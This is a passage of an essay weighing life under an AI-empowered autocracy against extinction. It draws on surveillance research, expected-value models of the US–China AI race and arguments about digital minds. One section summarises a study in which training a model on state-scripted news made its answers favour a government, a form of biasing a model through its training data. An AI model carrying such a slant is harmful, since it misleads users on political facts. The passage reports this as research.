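The Gulf monarchies seem to be a counterexample to the intelligence curse. Their governments have long relied mainly on oil and gas revenue, yet citizens receive free schooling, health care and often a public job, and the region's ladder scores are high. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) examines why some oil states are generous and others are not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s and later earned similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year in 1995–2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

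Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to replace them, and they used oil money to win over its potential recruits. Across many countries, oil states that faced such a movement had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that did not. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because people who want their own state are hard to win over with public services.

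On this account, citizens of the Gulf do well because their rulers once had reason to fear them. Generous programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents a reason to unite. Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt can produce welfare states, but they doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. A government that can detect nearly every conspiracy and defeat any uprising with drones could safely withdraw benefits.

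Gulf economies need the migrant workers who build their towers and clean their houses far more than they need many of the citizens in public offices. Yet these migrants have few political rights, usually cannot become citizens, and have long depended on an employer's sponsorship for permission to stay, although several governments have loosened the sponsorship rules. Useful labour evidently doesn't guarantee good treatment when employers can replace workers with other recruits from abroad, and people can live well without being useful if the state regards them as its own.

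This makes the Gulf weak evidence for both sides. Optimists can point to citizens who live comfortably under rulers who hardly need their taxes. But a regime that dominated the world with AI would have to decide who counted as a citizen, and billions of foreigners could end up like the Gulf's migrants, without even the bargaining power that migrants have because employers want their labor.

### The cost of watching everyone

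In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million, roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. Such an organisation is expensive, and its members have friends and consciences. AI that reads messages and recognises faces can do much of the same work with few people.

China already shows signs of this. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police forces hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and assigned more of the recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. The companies that won these contracts after local unrest each produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 50%. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so governments elsewhere can buy technology that the Chinese police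 paid them to develop.

Digital surveillance may also be less unpleasant than surveillance by informers. Informers make people distrust their neighbours and colleagues, whereas most people hardly notice a camera or a program that scans their messages. According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), which summarises a talk by Xu, both kinds deter political participation, but the digital kind can spread quickly without much public resistance because it intrudes less. On a hedonist view of wellbeing, replacing informers with software could make life under a dictatorship better, but it also makes the dictatorship harder to remove.

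But public acceptance has limits. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, described four increasingly intrusive forms of digital control to more than 2,000 Chinese internet users. Everyone read about the benefits, and randomly chosen groups also read about the state's intention to control people. Chen and Zhan argue that people weigh benefits against risks case by case, so they may accept cameras in public places but reject more intrusive measures once they understand the purpose. But a government that controls the news can keep that purpose vague.

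Monitoring may lose some of its effect as people get used to it. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that it makes people follow everyday rules more carefully at first, partly because they watch themselves and one another, but that they relax as they learn what they can get away with. People can learn this only if the authorities leave some offences unpunished. They would not learn it under an AI system that noticed every breach and fined people automatically.

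### Protest, soldiers and emigration

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether facial recognition prevents unrest. Police buy more of it after protests, so places with more unrest would have more equipment, and a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead used weather conditions that make protests more likely on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting, and tested whether those conditions had less effect where the police owned more AI.

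With an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the effect was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other government departments made a clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from efficient local government in general. The main estimate is only borderline statistically significant in some versions of the analysis, and Beraja and colleagues stress that China does not yet owe its political stability mainly to AI.

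Measuring unrest does not show how AI affects wellbeing. Chinese people protest about unpaid wages, seized land and pollution as well as about politics, and local officials sometimes give way. If AI prevents a protest against a polluting factory, the pollution may continue. People in a city with fewer protests could then rate their lives lower on the ladder question, or the same if they had stopped expecting anything better.

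When protests grow too large for the police, a ruler needs soldiers who will shoot. In 2011 Egypt's army declined to fire on the crowds in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak fell. Autonomous weapons that obeyed the ruler would remove the risk of such a refusal, which has probably restrained some dictators who never ordered their soldiers to shoot.

People who cannot change their government can sometimes leave. About three million East Germans did so before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. AI could make leaving easier, since a ruler who doesn't need people's labour has less reason to lock them in, but he also has less reason to make life attractive enough for them to stay. Nobody could escape by emigrating if one regime controlled the whole world.

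### What people would learn from AI

A government that controls the answers people get from AI can influence what they know and want. *Position* (2026) examines how censors could use methods for making AI follow human values. It notes that Chinese law already regulates what AI models may produce, and cites reports that Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have also tried to develop models that fit their governments' politics. It adds that private companies could use the same methods to promote their own views.

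State media also influence chatbots that the state does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of Chinese web text that developers use to train language models. About 1.6% of the documents, more than three million, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because others had copied the text across the internet.

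Waight and colleagues tested the effect by giving a small open model extra training on articles scripted by the state. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect. The researchers also found that commercial chatbots answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, chatbots answered more favourably about governments with tighter media control when asked in the local language. This last result is only a correlation, and the researchers think the influence has so far been unintentional.

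They did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind, though they cite many experiments in which AI persuaded people. If these answers also persuade people, contentment in an AI-empowered autocracy would be harder to interpret than contentment today. The New York Times gave the Beijing students an account that differed from their government's. A student who asked a foreign chatbot in Chinese might get an answer closer to the government's account and would have no particular reason to distrust it.

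### The death of rulers

A ruler's death has often brought relief that protest could not. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. China began its market reforms in 1978, two years after Mao died, and the growth behind its current ladder scores followed. Succession gives a country another chance at better rule, though three generations of the Kim family in North Korea show that it doesn't always help.

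AI could reduce the number of such chances. Medical advances might keep a leader alive much longer, or a leader might instruct AI systems to enforce his policies after his death. A decent ruler could use the same methods to stop a cruel successor from undoing his work, and the country would avoid violent struggles over succession. The effect therefore depends on which ruler holds power when the technology arrives. If Mao had been able to use it in 1960, China might never have had the reform era in which Gallup surveyed its people.

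### The decades that surveys missed

The Communist Party has governed mainland China for 77 years, but the surveys began only in 1990. They don't cover the famine of 1959–61, which by most estimates killed tens of millions of people, or the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, when Mao encouraged young people to attack officials, teachers and supposed class enemies.

One country's history is weak evidence about the risk of another disaster. A rough calculation that treats China's famine as a single event in 77 years and assumes a constant risk gives a 95% confidence interval from about once every 14 years to once every 3,000 years. The risk has surely not been constant, since China is now much richer and its leaders remember what happened. But in a forecast that covers centuries, we can't assume that future leaders will remember it too.

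The choice of regimes to study also makes authoritarian rule look better. Pollsters can interview people only under governments that still exist. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years before Vietnam's army overthrew them in 1979, and there are no satisfaction scores from their rule. Invasion, bankruptcy and revolt have removed many of the worst governments, so those that survive long enough to be ranked tend to be more competent. A regime that dominated the world with AI would face no foreign army, and it might survive however badly it governed.

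OscarD's hope that AI would prevent another Great Leap Forward is partly justified. During the Leap, local officials exaggerated their harvests, so the state took grain that farmers needed to eat. Satellite images and automated crop estimates would make such lies much easier to detect. But when Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and pressed on into the famine's worst year. Better information doesn't help if the ruler punishes whoever supplies it, and he could train an AI adviser to agree with him. Mao started the Cultural Revolution deliberately, to defeat rivals and renew the revolution, so it was not a planning error.

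### Why permanence makes character matter more

Over a long enough period, a country whose rulers can die or be removed gets a mixture of good and bad ones. Suppose nine in ten rulers would keep the average ladder score at 6 and the tenth would push it down to 1. A country with 30 successive rulers would have a 96% chance of at least one terrible reign (1 − 0.9^30), but its long-run average would probably be close to 5.5. If the first ruler stays in control forever, the expected score is still 5.5, but the country has a 90% chance of scoring 6 permanently and a 10% chance of scoring 1 permanently. A score of 1 is below every neutral point in the surveys except the lowest.

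Today's average score in China is therefore weak evidence about the outcome that matters most, because it reflects what leaders do while they still need workers and worry about unrest. A permanent ruler's own values would have far more influence on how people live. In surveys, people rate their own lives, and nobody has comparable data on how rulers would behave if nothing restrained them. The people who reach the top of an authoritarian party may also be unusually ambitious or ruthless, in which case the estimate of one in ten could be too optimistic.

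The same problem could arise in the United States, where a president who controlled obedient superintelligence could use it to stay in office. The LessWrong contributor who described Xi's dislike of welfarism still thought the United States was safer than China, partly because it has courts and other checks on its leaders. American voters would also have a few more chances to change direction before anyone made a political order permanent.

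### Digital minds

Many of OscarD's trillions of future beings could be digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated people that have experiences, if such things are possible. Surveys of living humans contain no information about them. People in Chengdu or Taipei rate their lives according to their health, families and incomes, whereas a digital mind's experiences would depend on how its makers designed it and what work they gave it. A government could treat its human citizens well while keeping its digital workers in constant distress.

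Asking the digital minds would not settle the matter, because developers can train a chatbot to put itself on step 8 of the ladder whether it feels content, miserable or nothing at all. A frightened person who overstates her happiness still knows she is unhappy, and researchers can look for signs of it. A regime might also design minds that truly enjoyed obedience. A hedonist would count their pleasure in full, while Sumner, who requires satisfaction to be autonomous, would have strong grounds for refusing to.

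This gap in the evidence matters because digital minds could far outnumber humans. If 10 billion humans lived 4 points above neutral alongside a trillion digital minds, an average of just 0.04 points below neutral among the digital minds would cancel the humans' surplus. If the digital minds instead averaged more than 0.04 points above neutral, they would contribute most of the good in that future.

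OscarD thinks a Western-led future would be more likely to give digital minds moral consideration, because concern for animals has spread further in the West, but concedes that American factory farming weakens the case. Animals cannot vote, and billions of them live in severe confinement in democracies whose citizens report some of the highest life satisfaction in the world.

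## How the evidence bears on the comparison with extinction

The seventh step of the argument is that an authoritarian-led future would be much better than extinction. Governments decide how fast to develop AI and on what terms, and each policy changes the chance of both outcomes, but they rarely choose directly between the two. Racing may raise the risk of extinction because developers have less time to make their systems safe, while restraint may make an authoritarian rival more likely to lead.

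### What a value for v decides

Let *p* be the probability of extinction and *q* the probability that an authoritarian state leads if humanity survives. With extinction worth 0, a democratic-led future worth 1 and an authoritarian-led future worth *v*, a policy has an expected value of

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q* × (1 − *v*))

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the average value of the future if humanity survives, which falls short of 1 to the extent that authoritarian leadership is likely and bad.

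Suppose a democratic future is worth 1, extinction 0, and an authoritarian future *v*. Racing carries a 0.2 chance of extinction (*p*) and, if humanity survives, a 0.2 chance of an authoritarian future (*q*). Restraint lowers *p* to 0.1 but raises *q* to 0.6. Racing is then worth 0.64 + 0.16*v* and restraint 0.36 + 0.54*v*, so restraint is better only if *v* is above about 0.74. If *v* is 0.5, racing is worth 0.72 and restraint 0.63. Someone who thought an authoritarian future would be full of good lives, and half as valuable as a democratic one, could therefore still have reason to double the risk of extinction to make that future less likely. Evidence that *v* is above zero is not enough to show that restraint is better.

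Restraint is worthwhile up to a break-even loss of value (1 − *v*), which equals the extinction risk it removes divided by the probability it adds of surviving under authoritarian leadership. In the example, this is 0.1 ÷ (0.54 − 0.16), or 0.26. The ratio depends heavily on what "restraint" means. The table keeps racing at 0.2 and 0.2 and compares it with four alternatives, all with invented numbers.

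| Alternative to racing | *p* | *q* | Better than racing if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Light safety rules | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| One side drops out | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| A treaty that both sides keep | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes roughly the case in the row on light safety rules. It estimates that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, and that the safety laws under discussion would add perhaps 1% to the cost of training a model, with later demands adding another 1%. American developers could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. By comparison, selling advanced chips to China could shrink the American advantage to about twofold. If that is right, such rules hardly change *q*, and someone deciding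 whether to support them doesn't need to know much about life under the Communist Party.

Judgments about wellbeing matter far more when restraint means losing a lot of influence. On the earlier estimates of how much the regime lowers ladder scores, China's present surplus above neutral is 91% of what it would be under democracy if the neutral point is 2, and 73% if it is 5. The main difficulty is whether these percentages can be used as values of *v*. If they can, restraint would be the better choice in the worked example with a neutral point of 2, and narrowly the worse choice with a neutral point of 5.

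### A simulated race with China

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum quantifies the comparison with a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and averages the results. Its author gave a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a future led by an international consortium that develops transformative AI without time pressure, and measured the other futures against that one.

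| Who leads | Average value | Standard deviation | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 0.95 | 0.25 | 10% |
| China, after a race | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% |
| China, without a race | 0.85 | 0.45 | 15% |
| International consortium | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2% |

The author gave several reasons for rating a China-led future so highly. All governments would probably do badly at what matters most, settling space wisely after long reflection. American officials might also ignore voters and keep the power for themselves. Which country led the transition may matter as little in the long run as the outcome of the Punic Wars does to a visitor to Europe today. Xi Jinping also seemed to the author less malevolent than the worst dictators in history.

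The remaining reason is the author's judgment that living in China "doesn't seem that bad" for an average citizen. The author would not give up 10% of a lifetime to avoid such a life, and had a former partner who grew up in China and whose life there did not sound much worse than life elsewhere. That refusal implies that life in China has at least 90% of the surplus of life in a freer country, which is close to the 91% above. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the 91% depends on a neutral point of 2 and the author was imagining an ordinary citizen, not a Uyghur.

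Racing had a slightly higher average value, 0.754 against 0.722 for leaving the field to China. The author then supposed that the United States would use its restraint to promote the international consortium. With a 10% chance of success, the value of restraint rose to 0.748, still just below racing. With a 20% chance, it rose to 0.774, above racing. The averages imply that the two policies are equal at about 13%.

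The model's result is so close partly because dropping out of the race barely changes the risk of extinction. The United States wins about 53% of the simulated races, so the average risk is 14.7% with a race and 15% without one. If China's risk without a race were below about 11%, dropping out would be better than racing even without a consortium.

Second, 53% is low for a country the author considered a year ahead. The simulation draws a separate arrival date for each country from a range spanning decades, so random variation often outweighs a one-year lead. In reality, if AI is hard to build, it will be hard for both countries. The author noticed that separate draws exaggerate the gap between the two countries' dates, but did not correct for it. If the United States won 80% of races, racing would be worth 0.81, and the consortium would need a 35% chance of success to match it.

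The value assigned to a China-led future matters even more. The next table varies it and keeps the author's other inputs, including the 0.05 bonus for avoiding a race.

| China-led value (race / no race) | Racing | Leaving the field to China | Chance of a consortium needed to match racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.81 | none |
| 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 13% |
| 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 34% |
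| 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 41% |

A drop from 0.8 to 0.5, which is well within one standard deviation of the author's estimate, changes the comparison from nearly tied to clearly favoring racing. By contrast, much higher extinction risks would leave the order unchanged. The author personally estimated the risk at about 55%, not the 10% used for an American lead. Multiplying the odds of extinction by the same factor in every scenario leaves racing ahead by 0.33 to 0.29, though a 7% chance of a consortium would then reverse the result.

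### Whether extinction risk depends on the leader

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that China would handle AI less safely than the United States. Researchers in the West have done most of the work on the danger of AI escaping human control. Because China is behind, any lead it gained would probably be too narrow for either side to risk slowing down, whereas an American lead could be large enough to allow a few months for safety work. State control might reduce racing among Chinese companies, but OscarD thinks this effect is fairly weak.

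*China won't win the AI race* predicts that the Communist Party will be more cautious than its American rivals. It cites China's refusal to buy advanced American chips, and court rulings that protect workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI, as signs that Beijing will put other priorities ahead of speed. It also acknowledges that officials in authoritarian systems tend to hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl, and that a Chinese engineer who went public with a warning would risk punishment. It concludes that a Chinese victory is unlikely but wouldn't be much worse than an American one.

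This disagreement affects the decision as much as the one about wellbeing does. If humanity survives, an authoritarian future might be worth 0.8 times as much as a democratic one. But if an authoritarian lead carries a 20% risk of extinction and a democratic lead 10%, that ratio falls to about 0.71 once the risks are included (0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9). If the risks are reversed, it rises to 0.9. Happiness surveys provide no evidence about which lead is riskier.

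### If the best futures are far better than anything today

Today's scores would be a reasonable guide to *v* if future lives resembled present ones, but MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, doubts that lives in the most important futures would. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. At exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the risk of extinction would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as feasible would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible level would gain as much as eliminating extinction risk.

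*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines these quantities through gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction is exactly as good as the worse future for certain. The essay defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace. Even this society might achieve very little of the value that is possible. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what humanity could achieve by settling every galaxy within reach. On that scale, countries that score 6 and 7 on the ladder would both be very near the bottom.

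Because *v* compares an authoritarian future with a democratic one, it would be close to 1 if both were equally likely to reach the best outcomes, whatever the surveys found. Suppose a democratic-led future has a 10% chance of becoming as good as possible, worth 1 on Forethought's scale, and otherwise resembles life today, worth 0.001. If an authoritarian-led future has only a 1% chance of reaching the best outcome, *v* is about 0.109. If ordinary life under the regime is also 20% worse than in a democracy, *v* falls only to 0.107. *v* therefore depends almost entirely on the two chances of reaching the best outcome.

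The chance of a very good outcome may depend on how a society corrects its moral mistakes. MacAskill shares OscarD's doubt that a few rulers would correct theirs. *How to make the future better* argues that a dictator probably won't both have good moral views and act on them, and that in a world with one ruler, people with better views have nobody to bargain with. Where power is divided, a group that cares about digital minds might give up something else in exchange for their protection. A commenter replied that competition between many groups can also derail moral and philosophical progress. Democracies are plausibly better at correcting moral mistakes, but their record on factory farming suggests the advantage may be small.

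Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model also illustrates the limits of survey evidence. It treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital beings, so one bad failure can remove most of the value of a future that does well in every other respect. If there are five factors and each is independently and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future is worth only about 0.03.

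Ladder scores measure at most one or two of these factors. With a neutral point of 2, China's surplus is 86% of Taiwan's. If an authoritarian future reached the same share of the democratic level on human wellbeing, *v* would still depend on the other four factors. It would be 0.86 if the future matched the democratic level on all four, 0.47 if it reached 86% on each, and 0.05 if it reached only half on each.

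*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures of negative value, which are easy to imagine. This is a serious omission for authoritarian futures, since a regime that filled the galaxy with suffering minds would have negative value. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best, so the result depends greatly on how many factors one counts.

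### The case for valuing ordinary good lives

Someone more sympathetic to the original argument could answer that a tiny fraction of an unimaginably large good may still be enormous. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for a million years and each lived to 100, there would be 100 trillion lives. If those lives were about as good as the average life in China today, with friends, children, work and meals worth looking forward to, then on the lower neutral points losing them would be a catastrophe. Moorhouse similarly warns in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best can sound barren or neutral when it may be neither.

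Many people would also reject the gambles that define the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that if their view is right, people should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that choosing the gamble on everyone's behalf might still be wrong. Someone who finds this absurd may think that once a civilisation is large and happy, making it larger or happier matters less and less.

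That belief raises *v* considerably. Suppose an authoritarian future contains 10 units of wellbeing and a democratic one 1,000. If value is proportional to wellbeing, *v* is 0.01. If value levels off, so that *W* units are worth *W* ÷ (*W* + 1), the two futures are worth 0.909 and 0.999, and *v* is 0.91. In the worked example, restraint is the much worse option if value is proportional to wellbeing and the better option if value levels off, even though the amount of wellbeing in each future is the same in both cases.

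Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that views on which value levels off with scale run into trouble. If value levels off for the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that its value still grows almost in proportion to its scale. If value levels off only for the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how one combines good and bad. If goods and bads level off separately, even a very small share of resources spent on suffering can outweigh most of the good, which is worrying if a regime keeps prison camps. If one subtracts the bad from the good first and only the net value levels off, an authoritarian future can be nearly as good as any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that version implausible, but it is close to how many people think.

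Some reasons to fear extinction do not depend on the size of the future either. In the worked example, racing adds ten percentage points of extinction risk, or about 800 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. MacAskill grants that duties to people in the present generally favour preventing catastrophe. Mogensen describes another view, that humanity is itself valuable and people ought to conserve it, as they might conserve an old forest. On that view, much of what matters survives under any government that keeps humanity going, and *v* moves closer to 1.

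Mogensen also notes that humanity could survive the next century and still die out later, so the value of surviving depends on what happens afterward. A single world government would have no rival to fight a nuclear war with, and might last longer than a world of competing democracies. If it lasted ten times as long and its people's lives were 60% as good, *v* would be 6. But a ruler whom nobody can correct may also make a mistake that kills everyone.

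Some philosophers doubt that human survival is good, whatever the form of government. Todd May, whom Mogensen discusses, thinks people should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because humans inflict so much torment on animals. Derek Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they will. If a democratic future were also worse than extinction, it could not serve as the 1 on the scale, and the comparison would have to be set up differently.

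### Stable totalitarianism as an existential risk

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) considered whether a global totalitarian regime could last for an extremely long time. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts such a regime as an existential risk and calls it an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". Humanity would survive but lose the chance of a much better future.

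An existential catastrophe in this sense need not be worse than extinction, or even unpleasant. If the best futures are as good as MacAskill thinks, a regime that permanently prevented anything better could forfeit nearly all of the future's potential value, even if all its subjects placed themselves on step 7 of the ladder. A regime can therefore be an existential risk even if its subjects have lives worth living.

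In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare (2024) thinks a totalitarian regime is unlikely to last thousands of years but could, because AI could weaken the foreign rivalry, resistance and succession struggles that have limited such regimes in the past.

*Stable totalitarianism* reports that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. At a million deaths a year, a regime that lasted 10,000 years would kill 10 billion people, more than are alive today. Yet if it ruled 10 billion people at a time, each with a potential lifespan of 100 years, about a trillion people would live under it, and the killings would cut short only 1% of their lives. Average satisfaction could stay well above neutral throughout. (A regime with no enemies left might also kill far fewer people, or, with machines to do the killing, far more.)

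The prospect of stable totalitarianism lowers *v* mainly by making other losses permanent. It would push *v* below zero only if suffering were very widespread or very intense.

### Futures worse than extinction

The Monte Carlo model includes some net-negative futures. A bell curve with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 puts about 5% of China-led futures after a race below zero. The share is about 3% for China-led futures without a race and about one in 14,000 for American-led futures. The author said only that the inputs gave some net-negative futures but not very many, and wasn't sure that a bell curve was the right shape.

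The shape matters because a bell curve has thin tails. The negative futures in the 5% average only about −0.2, which is mildly worse than extinction. If those futures were worth −10 each, the average for a China-led future would fall from 0.8 to 0.26. At −15 it would be about zero. In the worked example, restraint is the better option in the first of these three cases and much the worse option in the other two, but no survey could distinguish among them.

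A democratic-led future could also go badly. If it had a 2% chance of being worth −10 and were otherwise worth 1, its expected value would be 0.78. The China-led future, at 0.26, would then be worth about a third as much as the democratic-led one, instead of about a quarter.

A figure like −10 does not require everyone to be miserable. Suppose 99% of a population live 4 points above neutral. If the other 1% suffered so intensely that each life counted as 396 points below neutral, the good and the bad would cancel. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness, and with a weight of 10, about 40 points below neutral would be enough. Respondents could not report either level on a ladder that stops at 0.

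David_Althaus's survey on eternal punishment gives a little evidence about whether a ruler would create such suffering on purpose. Among Chinese respondents who passed the researchers' checks, a quarter believed that at least 10% of people deserve such pain. Even if many of these answers were careless, the minority who meant them would need to persuade a great many others in a democracy, whereas in a permanent autocracy it would be enough for one of them to be the ruler. But rulers are not a random sample of their people, and endorsing a statement in an online survey is very different from acting on it. Indifference may be the more likely cause of such suffering, if a regime found suffering minds useful and had no reason to care about them.

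Average satisfaction provides some information about these tails, because permanent power would be worrying in the hands of a government that already made most people miserable. Suppose one regime in ten is dangerous, meaning it would create a terrible future if nothing restrained it. Suppose also that 60% of dangerous regimes keep ladder scores near 6 for now, because they need workers and fear unrest, and that 80% of other regimes have scores near 6. Learning that a country scores near 6 then lowers the chance that its regime is dangerous from 10% to 7.7%.

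If a terrible future is worth −10 and any other is worth 0.86, that small change raises *v* from −0.23 to 0.02, which moves the authoritarian future from worse than extinction to slightly better. The starting guess, which rests on history and on views about human nature, matters much more than the survey score. Starting from a 5% chance of a terrible future instead of 10% would have put *v* at 0.45 after the same evidence.

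Very negative values of *v* also lead to conclusions that few people would accept. With *v* at −10, the average surviving future would be worse than extinction if the chance of authoritarian leadership exceeded 9%, and anyone who trusted the formula would then have to welcome the end of humanity. That implication is a good reason to distrust the formula when guesses about the worst outcomes dominate the result, since nobody can estimate their probability or severity to within a factor of ten. MacAskill similarly warns against following abstract arguments to recommendations that seem harmful by common-sense standards.

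Better evidence about the extreme outcomes would come from how rulers treat those who can neither pay nor threaten them, such as prisoners, stateless migrants and animals. Most people, and perhaps all digital minds, would be in a similar position under a ruler with obedient superintelligence.
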